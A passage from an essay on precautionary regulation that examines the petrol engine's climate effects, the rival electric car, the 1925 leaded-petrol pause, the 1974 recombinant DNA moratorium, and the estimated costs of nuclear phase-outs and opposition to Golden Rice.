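Carbon dioxide, by contrast, mixes through the whole atmosphere, and much of it stays there for centuries, so each year's exhaust adds to what earlier years left. No country can escape the warming or stop it alone, and ending all emissions tomorrow would not bring the old climate back. This is a global harm by the definition used so far, so the engine doesn't belong on a list of technologies whose risks were only local.

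Scientists had published the mechanism of global warming before the car existed. In 1859 the Irish physicist John Tyndall showed that carbon dioxide absorbs radiant heat. In 1896, the year Parliament eased restrictions on light vehicles, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the gas warms the ground. He was trying to explain the ice ages, and he estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by about 5 or 6°C, somewhat more than most scientists now expect.

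Arrhenius understood that burning coal added carbon dioxide to the air, but he expected large changes to take centuries or longer. In a popular book a decade later, he looked forward to better weather and bigger harvests, especially in cold countries such as his own.

Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, went further in 1938. Using temperature records from weather stations around the world, he argued that the Earth was already warming by about 0.005°C a year and that carbon dioxide from fuel could explain more than half of this. Most of the meteorologists who discussed his paper doubted it. Callendar thought the warming would help farming at the northern limits of cultivation and hold off the return of the glaciers. By 1938, Americans had registered about 30 million motor vehicles.

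Scientific advisers first warned an American president in 1965 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might change the climate harmfully. For most of a century, the uncertainty had been less about the physics than about whether the effect would be large, soon and bad. A government that applied the Rio wording in 1900 would have found no threat of serious damage to act on, and the leading expert would have described the effect as a benefit. A precautionary rule could have restrained the engine for other reasons, such as noise or crashes, but it is hard to see how it could have done so because of the climate. This weakens the argument that precaution would have prevented the engine's harm to the climate.

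The economic historian Joel Mokyr calls such unexpected effects "bite-back" in Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* and considers the rise of fossil fuels the greatest example. He contrasts it with leaded petrol, which one country could deal with alone. He also argues that economists overstate past growth when they treat a costly side effect as free.

His criticism applies to the tractor estimate, which subtracts the price of fuel but not the damage from burning it, but the correction appears to be small. Farmers spent $416 million on tractor fuel in 1954. At an assumed price of 20 cents a gallon, that bought about 2 billion gallons, which released about 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from each tonne released in 2020 at about $190. At that rate the tractors did about $4 billion of damage, or roughly $400 million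 in 1954 dollars. Including this damage would double the cost of the fuel but lower the saving only from 8.0 to about 7.9 per cent of output.

Mokyr recalls that *The Economist* once asked whether anyone would have adopted the engine if its users had paid its full environmental cost from the start. At the same $190, a carbon charge comes to about 45 cents on a litre of petrol. British drivers have long paid more than that in fuel duty and kept driving, so a carbon charge alone would probably have led to fewer and lighter cars rather than none.

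These calculations depend heavily on the $190 figure, which could be far too low if warming is worse than economists expect. They also weigh gains to American consumers in the 1950s against losses to people elsewhere, many of them not yet born, who had no say.

### No cars, or different cars?

In 1900 petrol cars made up only 20 per cent of American car production, and electric and steam cars made up the rest, the economic historians Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen report in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*. It would have been odd at the time to assume that stopping the petrol engine meant a world without cars, as critics who imagine precaution stopping it usually do.

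In 2021 Taalbi and Nielsen published a study in *Nature Energy* on why petrol cars became dominant. They used data on more than 36,000 car models that American firms made between 1895 and 1942. According to Anthropocene's *Q* (2021), they matched each car's specifications with local conditions, including roads, petrol supplies and electricity generation, and built a mathematical model of how carmakers chose which type to produce.

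Electric cars cost more than petrol cars on average, but Taalbi and Nielsen found that this was mainly because firms aimed them at richer buyers. Once the researchers allowed for performance and other features, prices were about equal. Electric cars also had a similar range to petrol cars, averaging about 90 miles on a charge in the 1910s. These findings count against the usual explanation that electric cars lost out because they were worse and cost more. Makers of electric cars tended to be in counties where electricity had come early and was expanding fast. Their heavy cars also needed good roads, which were rare outside cities.

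Taalbi and Nielsen then used the model to predict what carmakers would have built if the America of 1902 had had the electricity supply it really had in 1917 or 1922. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, reports that with a grid twenty years ahead of the real one, electric cars might have reached 68 to 79 per cent of the market and cut carbon dioxide emissions per car by 60 per cent. Taalbi and Nielsen estimate the reduction at up to 75 per cent for each mile travelled in 1940. They think the most plausible outcome is a dual system, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside.

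These figures call for caution. The data cover the models that firms made, so they are better evidence of what manufacturers chose to build than of what drivers wanted. Firms may also have made electric cars in well-electrified counties partly because wealthy city buyers lived there, and a statistical model can separate the effect of wealth from that of electricity supply only as well as its other data allow. Above all, the counterfactual requires a large change to history. In the early 1930s, most American households still had no electricity, or a poor supply, because private companies could not profit from connecting them. Someone would have had to pay for a grid twenty years early, and a country willing to do that would have differed in other ways.

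Historians have other explanations for the defeat of the electric car. In Verfassungsblog, Maas attributes it to taste, since Americans saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Kirsch, in *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History*, says the contest was over by the early 1900s, which would leave even an early grid little time to change the result. He also blames the failure of the Electric Vehicle Company, which lost a great deal of money and defaulted in 1907. He told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that its shadow "hung over the industry for years". These explanations are compatible. If it took several factors for petrol to win, the contest was fairly close, and a modest restraint on petrol cars could have helped the electric car.

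A city council in 1900 could have kept petrol cars off its central streets because they were noisy and smelly and had to be started with a crank that could injure the driver. It would not have needed to know anything about the climate. Electric cars would have been the obvious replacement, and carmakers would have had a reason to improve batteries. On Taalbi and Nielsen's figures, the climate might have benefited considerably. But officials could just as easily have restricted electric vehicles instead. The two-ton limit that the House of Lords considered in 1896 would have allowed most of the petrol cars on the Continent but excluded the electric bus.

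Electric cars would not have prevented most of the road deaths, because an electric car is no less dangerous to a pedestrian than a petrol car of the same weight and speed. Outside the cities, electric power was a much worse alternative. A farmer in Kansas in 1920 usually had no power line, and no battery of the time could have pulled a plough all day. Restricting petrol cars in cities might have done little harm, but banning the engine everywhere would have sent the farmer back to his horses, a loss that Steckel and White tried to measure.

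## Two pauses that did happen: leaded petrol in 1925 and recombinant DNA in 1974

Keeping petrol cars out of city centres would have sacrificed far less than banning the engine, and a restraint can be narrower still. In 1925 American companies stopped selling leaded petrol while a committee of doctors studied whether it was poisoning people. In 1974 biologists stopped doing certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Both pauses were short and began when people suspected the main harm but had not shown it. The lead did enormous damage after sales resumed, while the dangerous bacteria the biologists feared never appeared.

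### Deaths at the refinery

Early petrol engines tended to "knock". Some of the fuel exploded at the wrong moment, which wasted power and strained the engine. In December 1921 researchers under Thomas Midgley at General Motors found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol prevented knocking. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, a history very critical of the companies, reports that treating a gallon cost one cent. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923 under the name "ethyl", which did not mention lead.

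Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922 the Public Health Service asked the company whether the additive might endanger the public. Midgley replied that the company had considered the problem very seriously but had no experimental data.

In October 1924 workers making the concentrated additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and become violent. Five died within a week. Counts of deaths across the three companies making the additive range from 11 to at least 19. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol.

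The deaths proved that the concentrated additive could kill the people who made it, but not that exhaust from the diluted fuel could harm anyone in the street. Midgley pointed out that more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had handled the fuel for over a year without a report of illness. The government's Bureau of Mines, under a contract that let General Motors control the release of the results, had also exposed animals to the exhaust and found little danger. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's best-known expert on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust build up.

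The companies suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and on 20 May the Surgeon General, head of the Public Health Service, held a conference in Washington. The transcript that accompanies Howell, Chesley and colleagues' *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) includes a speech by Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had worked on war gases. Henderson argued that lead accumulates in the body and that many printers and painters already carried about as much as they could tolerate, so a little more from exhaust could make large numbers of them ill even if it did nothing to a healthy driver. He also complained that the Surgeon General had no legal power to permit or forbid the fuel, and said the law would have protected the public if petrol had been a food.

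### What a study of 252 men could detect

The conference asked for a committee to report by 1 January 1926 if possible. The Surgeon General's committee (1926) had seven members. The Public Health Service did the fieldwork in a few months in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some garages had used leaded petrol since 1923.

The doctors examined 252 men in five groups. One doctor took each man's work history and gave him a random number, so the others did not know who had worked with lead. Chemists measured the lead in the men's faeces, and other staff searched their blood for "stippled" red cells, an early sign of lead in the body.

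| Group | Men | Share with more than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash in the faeces |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers, ordinary petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers, leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and fuel workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 6% |
| Garage and fuel workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
| Factory workers in heavy lead dust | 61 | over 80% |

The drivers showed no effect. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol carried somewhat more lead than those who didn't, and blood tests gave the same result, but none had recognisable lead poisoning. The doctors did find clear symptoms among the factory workers, whom the committee had included to check its methods.

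This study was careful for its time and answered a narrow question fairly well, but it was small. If the fuel were poisoning one in every 45 men who worked with it, a sample of 134 would still contain no cases about one time in twenty. The typical man had worked with leaded petrol for only about two years. All were adult men fit enough to work, so the study could not have found harm to children, and nobody tested whether lead affected the men's thinking.

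It also took its measurements when leaded petrol was still uncommon. To estimate how much lead the public would breathe if everyone used it, one committee member relied on a test by the Ethyl company's own laboratory, which suggested that 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine. Kovarik writes that independent scientists who measured the air in the 1960s found far more lead than the committee member had predicted.

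The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided the states regulated it properly. Its members acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence and warned that widespread use might create very different conditions, and that even a slight build-up of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease in susceptible people. They said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged Congress to pay for it.

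Sales resumed in 1926, and independent research stalled for about forty years. Robert Kehoe, a university professor who was also medical director of the Ethyl company, did most of the research in those decades. He held that some lead in the body was natural and that below a threshold it did no harm.

### From 1926 to 2021

Leaded petrol soon made up about 90 per cent of the American market. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had found lead contamination while working out the age of the Earth, published evidence that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* gives 1979 as the date of the first convincing evidence that fairly low levels of lead reduce children's IQ.

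The 1926 committee therefore could not have had the decisive evidence, though gathering it need not have taken another fifty-three years. In 1943 the doctor Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children with a history of lead poisoning. The lead industry offered him research money and, when he refused, threatened to sue. If Congress had paid for the follow-up that the committee wanted, someone might have compared children's lead levels with their schoolwork decades earlier.

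American officials began to remove lead before 1979. From the mid-1970s new cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruined the converters. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refiners to cut the lead in their petrol in stages. The Ethyl company sued and won at first, but in 1976 the full appeals court ruled that the law was precautionary and that the agency did not have to prove actual harm before acting. The United States banned the last leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to use it, stopped in July 2021, according to ZME Science (2022).

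McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) made the best-known estimate of the damage in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They used national surveys of lead in young children's blood, which began in 1976. For 1940 to 1975, they predicted blood lead from the amount of leaded petrol that Americans bought, assuming that the two had the same relationship as in later years. To convert blood lead levels into lost IQ points, they used an estimate from studies of children in several countries.

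For Americans alive in 2015, the total came to 824,097,690 points, or an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost 5.9 points on average. The method is not nearly precise enough to justify the final digits of the total. The total covers lead from every source, including paint and pipes, although petrol was the largest source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. It leaves out everyone who had died by 2015 and everyone outside the United States. If petrol caused only half of the loss, that was still over 400 million points. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) reports that the same researchers later estimated that lead had caused many extra cases of depression and anxiety.

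### What the alternatives would have cost

The companies told the 1925 conference that no other additive would work. Frank Howard of Standard Oil said the industry did not feel that a possible hazard justified giving up something that had come "like a gift from heaven." Hamilton told General Motors' head of research, Charles Kettering, that there were thousands of better things to put in petrol.

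Kovarik found that the companies knew of several alternatives to lead. Blending 10 to 20 per cent ethanol into petrol was about as effective as lead at preventing knock, and drivers in roughly two dozen countries already used such blends. In September 1925 Howard himself wrote to Kettering that blends with benzol, a coal product consisting mostly of benzene, were "equal or superior" to leaded petrol in preventing knock. Some historians have rated the alternatives less highly. David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, who described the 1920s dispute in *A 'Gift of God'?*, wrote in 1989 that leaded petrol allowed the car to develop into essentially the one we know.

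Nobody seems to have calculated what a longer pause would have cost, but a rough estimate is possible. In 1923 Midgley hoped to capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or $36 million a year, which implies sales of 1.2 billion gallons. Suppose that refiners had used a blend with 15 per cent alcohol for all of that and that plain petrol cost them 12 cents a gallon. The extra cost of alcohol over lead is then:

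Extra cost per gallon = 0.15 × (price of alcohol − 12 cents) − 1 cent for the lead saved

The Ford Motor Company told a member of the committee that producers could make alcohol for 10 to 20 cents a gallon. At 20 cents, the blend would have cost 0.2 cents a gallon more than leaded petrol, or about $2 million a year. Ford was competing with General Motors, and its estimate may have been too low. At 50 cents, the difference would have been 4.7 cents a gallon, or $56 million a year. Alcohol also holds about a third less energy than petrol, so drivers would have needed more fuel, at a cost of perhaps another $10 million. The total would still have been less than 0.1 per cent of American output at the time.

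Lead would have become harder to replace as motoring grew. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) recounts that Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said there would not be enough spare grain to make the alcohol. He was wrong for a fifth of the 1923 market, which would have needed only about 3 per cent of the maize crop. By 1950, however, Americans were burning roughly 40 billion gallons of petrol a year, and putting 15 per cent alcohol in all of it would have taken most of the crop. Refiners would have had to rely more on benzol or on better ways of refining oil, which they were already developing. Benzol was dangerous too, because the benzene in it causes leukaemia. A ban on lead could have replaced one poison with another, as Sunstein's objection to strong precaution would suggest, though probably not with one as damaging to children.

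In 1996 the World Bank estimated that the health savings from removing lead were more than ten times the cost. That figure applies to modern refineries, so it can't be applied directly to 1926. But the harm so far exceeds the cost of avoiding it that the conclusion hardly depends on the details.

### Biologists stop their own experiments

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 they could insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and so make many copies of the gene. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut.

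In 1971 Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning work with DNA from a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells. He raised the alarm because he worried that the DNA might get into gut bacteria and give people cancer, as he recalls in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022). Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off.

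In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. The first was giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not have in nature. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories urged care with other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop using it. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause would delay or perhaps end some worthwhile research.

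They had no power to enforce this, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone complied. People now often compare their letter with a 2023 letter on artificial intelligence, as Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* does.

### Rules that could loosen

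In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume the work. Most agreed that it should go ahead under safeguards. The meeting's summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment. Researchers at the lowest level wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench, while those at the highest worked behind airlocks and showered on the way out. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, still had to wait. The scientists wanted the standards to be strictest at the start and expected to revise them up or down as they learned more.

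The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most of this research, turned the plan into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines combined four grades of laboratory, P1 to P4, with three grades of bacteria, EK1 to EK3. EK2 work, for instance, required a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, so protection did not depend entirely on researchers avoiding mistakes.

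The guidelines also set out how to amend them. Over the next few years researchers handled many recombinant bacteria without the harm that people had feared. To test the danger directly, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. In December 1978 the NIH relaxed the rules substantially, and it kept revising them every few months. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of Europe's part in the debate, the 1978 version also suggested shifting the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions.

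The guidelines were not revised automatically. Donald Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that when the revision came, the health secretary received a mock telegram from the Vatican, announcing it in Latin to celebrate the end of a long struggle.

### How much did the pause delay?

Insulin gives a rough measure of how long the pause might have delayed a treatment. In September 1978 the new company Genentech and its partners announced that they had made human insulin in bacteria, and in October 1982 American regulators approved it for people with diabetes. The pause itself lasted seven months, from the letter to Asilomar, and the NIH's guidelines came sixteen months after that. If insulin was delayed by the full 23 months, patients could have had it in late 1980 without the delay.

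The true delay was probably shorter. Work on the insulin gene did not fall under either type of postponed experiment, and laboratories kept working on other problems in those months. The 1976 rules did slow some of Genentech's competitors. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human gene to a high-security military laboratory at Porton Down in England, where the experiment failed. Genentech built its insulin genes from chemicals instead of copying them from human tissue, so it could work under milder rules.

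Patients also had a substitute in insulin from pigs and cattle, which doctors had used to treat diabetes since the 1920s and which worked well for most people. By the logic of Fogel's social saving, the loss was therefore at most two years of human insulin's advantage over animal insulin, plus similar delays to other products and to research. Nobody has reliably estimated the loss from delayed research.

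The scientists later disagreed about whether the pause had been necessary. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but soon decided the danger was imaginary and campaigned against the rules. Maxine Singer, who had helped organise Asilomar, still defended the early caution, but by 1979 she thought the NIH was relaxing its guidelines too slowly. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg believed the technology may owe much of its success to the early caution. Pollack and Cobb likewise credit the debate with measures that let people use the technology safely.

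With hindsight, Watson was right about the danger, and the pause was a false positive. But in 1974 neither he nor Berg had the data to show it, and Watson had signed the letter calling for the pause. Berg's claim is harder to test. The rules reassured the public, but the controversy had also spread some of the alarm. The best argument for the pause is that it had little downside, so it only had to prevent a little expected harm to be worthwhile.

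### Evidence and the end of a pause

The companies could resume selling leaded petrol once the committee had reported, and the committee had a deadline. Under the Asilomar approach, biologists had to meet conditions for each kind of experiment, and anyone who wanted milder ones had to justify them with evidence. This approach looks much better, but it would not necessarily have protected people from lead. If the Surgeon General had adopted rules that loosened after two years without illness, they would have loosened in 1926, because the early evidence was reassuring.

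The difference is partly in the harms. A dangerous bacterium could have made laboratory workers or test animals ill within weeks or months. Lead did its worst damage slowly, to children, at levels that caused no obvious symptoms, and the damage increased as traffic grew. For a harm like that, a rule has to tighten when exposure rises, and someone independent has to keep measuring. The leaded petrol committee asked for continued study but did not make the return to sale depend on it. The NIH, by contrast, paid for most of the research it was regulating and could withdraw the money. But it was also promoting that research, and the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes how the biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned against making it the regulator.

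### One additive, not the car

Both pauses cost little, mainly because they were narrow. In 1925 Americans went on driving with ordinary petrol or benzol blends. Howard told the conference that civilisation rested on "oil and motors", but nobody had proposed to take away either. By the rough estimate above, replacing lead in Midgley's share of the market would have cost less than 0.1 per cent of national output, while the tractor alone was worth about 8 per cent in 1954. Counting the benefits of the car as the cost of a ban on leaded petrol therefore overstates that cost many times over.

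How much of a technology officials restrain matters as much as how long they restrain it. A permanent ban on lead in petrol would have cost far less than a ten-year ban on petrol engines. But restraining one part of a technology works only if the danger comes from that part. Refiners could take the lead out of petrol but not the carbon, so nobody could have dealt with the car's effect on the climate in the same way.

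People also have to agree on how much to restrict. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts that on the day the NIH issued its guidelines in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a ban on all recombinant DNA research in the city, including at Harvard and MIT. The council settled for a temporary halt to the riskier work and asked a panel of residents to study it. In early 1977 it let the research proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

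## Nuclear power and Golden Rice: restraint whose cost has been estimated

Governments have restrained nuclear power and Golden Rice, a rice genetically modified to supply vitamin A, for much longer than the pauses of 1925 and 1974, and researchers have estimated how many deaths this caused. These are the best examples critics of precaution have, because the restraint really happened and people kept dying from coal smoke and vitamin A deficiency, which the two technologies could have reduced.

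The estimates are most reliable for reactors that were already running when governments closed them, because researchers don't have to guess whether those reactors would have been built or at what price.

### Closing reactors that worked

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting atoms and gives off almost no smoke or carbon dioxide while it runs. In early 2011 Germany had seventeen reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. That March an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and about 250,000 Germans joined protests against nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government had recently agreed to let the newest reactors run into the 2030s, but it now closed eight older ones and scheduled the rest to close by 2022. The last three ran until April 2023.

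Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the effects up to the end of 2017, by which time ten reactors had closed. They trained a machine-learning program on hourly records to predict how much electricity each German power plant would produce, given demand, weather, fuel prices and the plant's characteristics. They ran the program twice, once with the closures and once as if the reactors had stayed open.

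The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal plants replaced more than half of this, and gas plants and imports replaced most of the rest. The three economists used each plant's emissions and earlier studies of pollution's health effects to calculate that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

| Effect of the closures | Cost per year, $ billion |
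|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage, at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Higher cost of producing electricity | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total (items are rounded) | 12.2 |

The total depends heavily on the value placed on each death. It assumes $7.9 million, and at $3 million it falls to $6.4 billion. Jarvis and colleagues also estimated the pollution deaths using air monitors near the plants, and got damage of $4.3 billion, about half the figure in the table. They call the two results consistent, which overstates the agreement, but the monitor method counts only people living within 20 km of a plant, and smoke travels much farther.

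The closures may also have encouraged Germany to build more wind and solar power. Allowing for this lowers the total to $10.4 billion. Jarvis and colleagues (2022) reduced their estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the journal version of the study. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that the data for this version ran to 2019 and that coal and imports were still replacing most of the lost nuclear power.

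A bad accident would cost far more than any of these yearly figures, so the closures could still be worthwhile if they prevented one. In the working paper, Jarvis and colleagues assume that the reactors would otherwise have closed ten years later. On that assumption, the phase-out costs about $250 billion in total, compared with up to $750 billion for the Fukushima accident. The phase-out would break even if the chance of an accident on that scale in Germany between 2011 and 2032 were one in three.

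They cite an estimate that there is an even chance of another Fukushima somewhere in the world within 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk over 21 years is about 1 per cent at most. Even at a cost of €3 billion a year, the phase-out would break even only if the chance of such an accident in Germany were roughly one in ten. German reactors could have been more dangerous than average, but hardly about ten times as dangerous.

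### Cold homes in Japan

After the Fukushima accident, Japan's other reactors shut down one by one, and by May 2012 none was running. Power companies replaced them with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by different amounts in different regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, used these differences to study the effects of higher prices and found that households used less electricity and more people died in very cold weather.

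They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28 per cent of the population. If the effect was the same elsewhere, the national total was about 4,600. These figures cover only deaths linked to price, so they leave out any caused by smoke from the extra fuel.

Neidell and colleagues compare the deaths from the shutdown with those from the accident itself, which they put at 1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They conclude that stopping nuclear production probably killed more people than the accident did. But the shutdown should be compared with the accidents it might have prevented, because closing other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened.

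The shutdown still looks hard to justify. To balance the deaths in those 21 cities alone, it would have had to prevent nearly one more accident as deadly as Fukushima within four years. That would imply a very high risk of accidents, even for a country with Japan's earthquakes. A short closure to check each plant's tsunami defences would be easier to justify, because fewer people would die in the first winter alone and inspectors might find faults.

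The evacuation deaths are hard to classify because they resulted from precaution as well as from the accident. Officials moved people, many of them old and frail, to protect them from radiation. The accident's toll is much smaller if these deaths are attributed to the evacuation instead of the reactor. However, officials had to decide while the reactors were still out of control, and some evacuation was clearly reasonable.

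### What nuclear power has saved, and what it might have saved

Pushker Kharecha and the climate scientist James Hansen looked at the benefits of the reactors that countries did build. Their method is simple:

Deaths averted = nuclear electricity produced × (deaths per unit from fossil fuels − deaths per unit from nuclear power)

In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, Kharecha and Hansen's average estimate is that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution up to 2009. Their upper estimate was over 7.5 million, according to *Life-saving case for nuclear* by World Nuclear News, the industry's own news service. The range is wide mainly because researchers disagree about how many people a given amount of coal power kills.

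The answer also depends on what would have replaced the reactors, as Fogel's answer depended on canals. Kharecha and Hansen assumed almost entirely coal. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues criticised the paper for favouring nuclear power over other ways of replacing fossil fuels. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) replied that they had not assumed nuclear power was the only major option. Coal seems the right assumption for most countries in the 1970s and 1980s, because wind and solar power were tiny and the best sites for large dams were often already in use. It is a less safe assumption for later decades, when gas and then renewables became cheaper.

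These deaths measure the value of the nuclear power people had, so they are not the cost of restraint. To estimate that cost, someone has to work out how many more reactors countries would have built. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a draft they mark as preliminary, tried this for the years after the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. They compared how fast the number of working reactors grew before and after the accident in the 34 countries that have ever had one:

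0.301 fewer reactors per country per year × 34 countries × 38 years ≈ 389 reactors

They then used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020 and found that pollution in the nearest city fell by more than 15 per cent when a nuclear plant opened. From this they estimated that each plant saved about 816,000 years of life, which implies that 318 million years were lost worldwide because of Chernobyl.

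Makarin and colleagues warn readers, with good reason, not to take this number literally. The 389 are reactors, but the pollution estimate is per plant, and many plants have two or more reactors, so multiplying the two figures probably counts part of the benefit more than once. The calculation also attributes the whole slowdown to Chernobyl, although many other things changed in the 1980s.

They also found that democracies kept old reactors running because they built few new ones after 1986. Their reactors became 3.75 years older on average, relative to those in other countries, and older reactors have more accidents. According to figures quoted in the draft, a serious core accident is at least sixteen times less likely in a modern reactor than in one of the older generation. People who opposed new reactors because of Chernobyl may therefore have left the public with more dangerous ones.

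### Why countries stopped building

Many people reject the idea that fear stopped nuclear power. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) calls the accident only one of the factors that made nuclear power hard to sell. The usual alternative explanation is that reactors became too expensive and countries needed fewer of them.

The dates support this explanation, at least in the United States. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year before the oil crisis of 1973 and less than half as fast afterwards. Power companies had ordered reactors to meet demand that never came, and they later cancelled every one they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not happen until 1979. Reactors take many years to build, so decisions made in the mid-1970s partly caused the shortage of new ones in the late 1980s.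 Countries also tend to build reactors when they are growing richer, according to research by Matthew Fuhrmann summarised in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016).

Chernobyl could still have quickly affected plants under construction. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributed the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Delay is especially costly for nuclear power because most of the expense comes before the plant sells any electricity, and the company pays interest throughout. Makarin and colleagues write that regulators often changed their requirements while a plant was half built, which forced builders to redo work.

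Precaution was one cause of the cost, so the two are difficult to separate. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) gives some evidence from American states that precaution raised costs. Nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more environmentalist politics, but coal plants did not. If wages or land prices were the reason, coal plants should have cost more there too. This isn't proof, because nuclear plants might still differ in some other way, such as needing more specialised labour.

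Comparisons between countries are mixed. South Korea reduced its building costs over time, which suggests that reactors don't have to become more expensive. But France's costs rose even though a single state company built standard designs with strong government support. Two reactors in Georgia, among the first new ones in the United States for decades, were supposed to cost $14 billion but cost more than $30 billion. Makarin and colleagues estimate that recent Chinese reactors cost $2 billion each and took four to six years to build, though China's first reactors of the same American design as Georgia's took about nine years. Inexperienced builders and unfinished designs caused much of the trouble with that model, and loosening safety rules would not have fixed those problems.

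In a few cases, politics was clearly decisive. Austria finished a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and in 1978 its voters narrowly decided not to switch it on. The vote came before Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, so Austria is a better example of precaution than Germany. Elsewhere, the evidence suggests that slow demand would have ended the boom in reactor orders even without much public fear, and that regulation and opposition then made a recovery harder. Precaution therefore can't explain all 389 missing reactors, but the number it prevented is probably well above zero.

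Some of the opposition had little to do with safety. Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil fuel companies raised their political donations by about 40 per cent, relative to other companies, in the election cycle after Chernobyl. Politicians who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often, a pattern that did not exist before the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more speeches against nuclear energy after the accident, but not more about health in general. Like the railways that lobbied for the red flag law, these groups stood to gain from restricting a competitor. The donations could have followed the politicians' views instead of changing them.

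### Golden Rice and the 1.4 million life-years

White rice contains no beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Children who eat mostly rice can therefore become deficient in the vitamin, and the deficiency damages their sight and weakens their resistance to infection. The World Health Organization has long estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind from it every year and that half of them die within twelve months of losing their sight.

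In 2000 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had added genes from a daffodil and a bacterium to rice, so that the grain itself made beta-carotene and turned yellow. They intended poor farmers to have it without paying a licence fee. Greenpeace and other groups opposed it because they feared that the new genes would spread to other rice, that the food might have unknown effects on health, and that a popular humanitarian crop would open the way for commercial ones.

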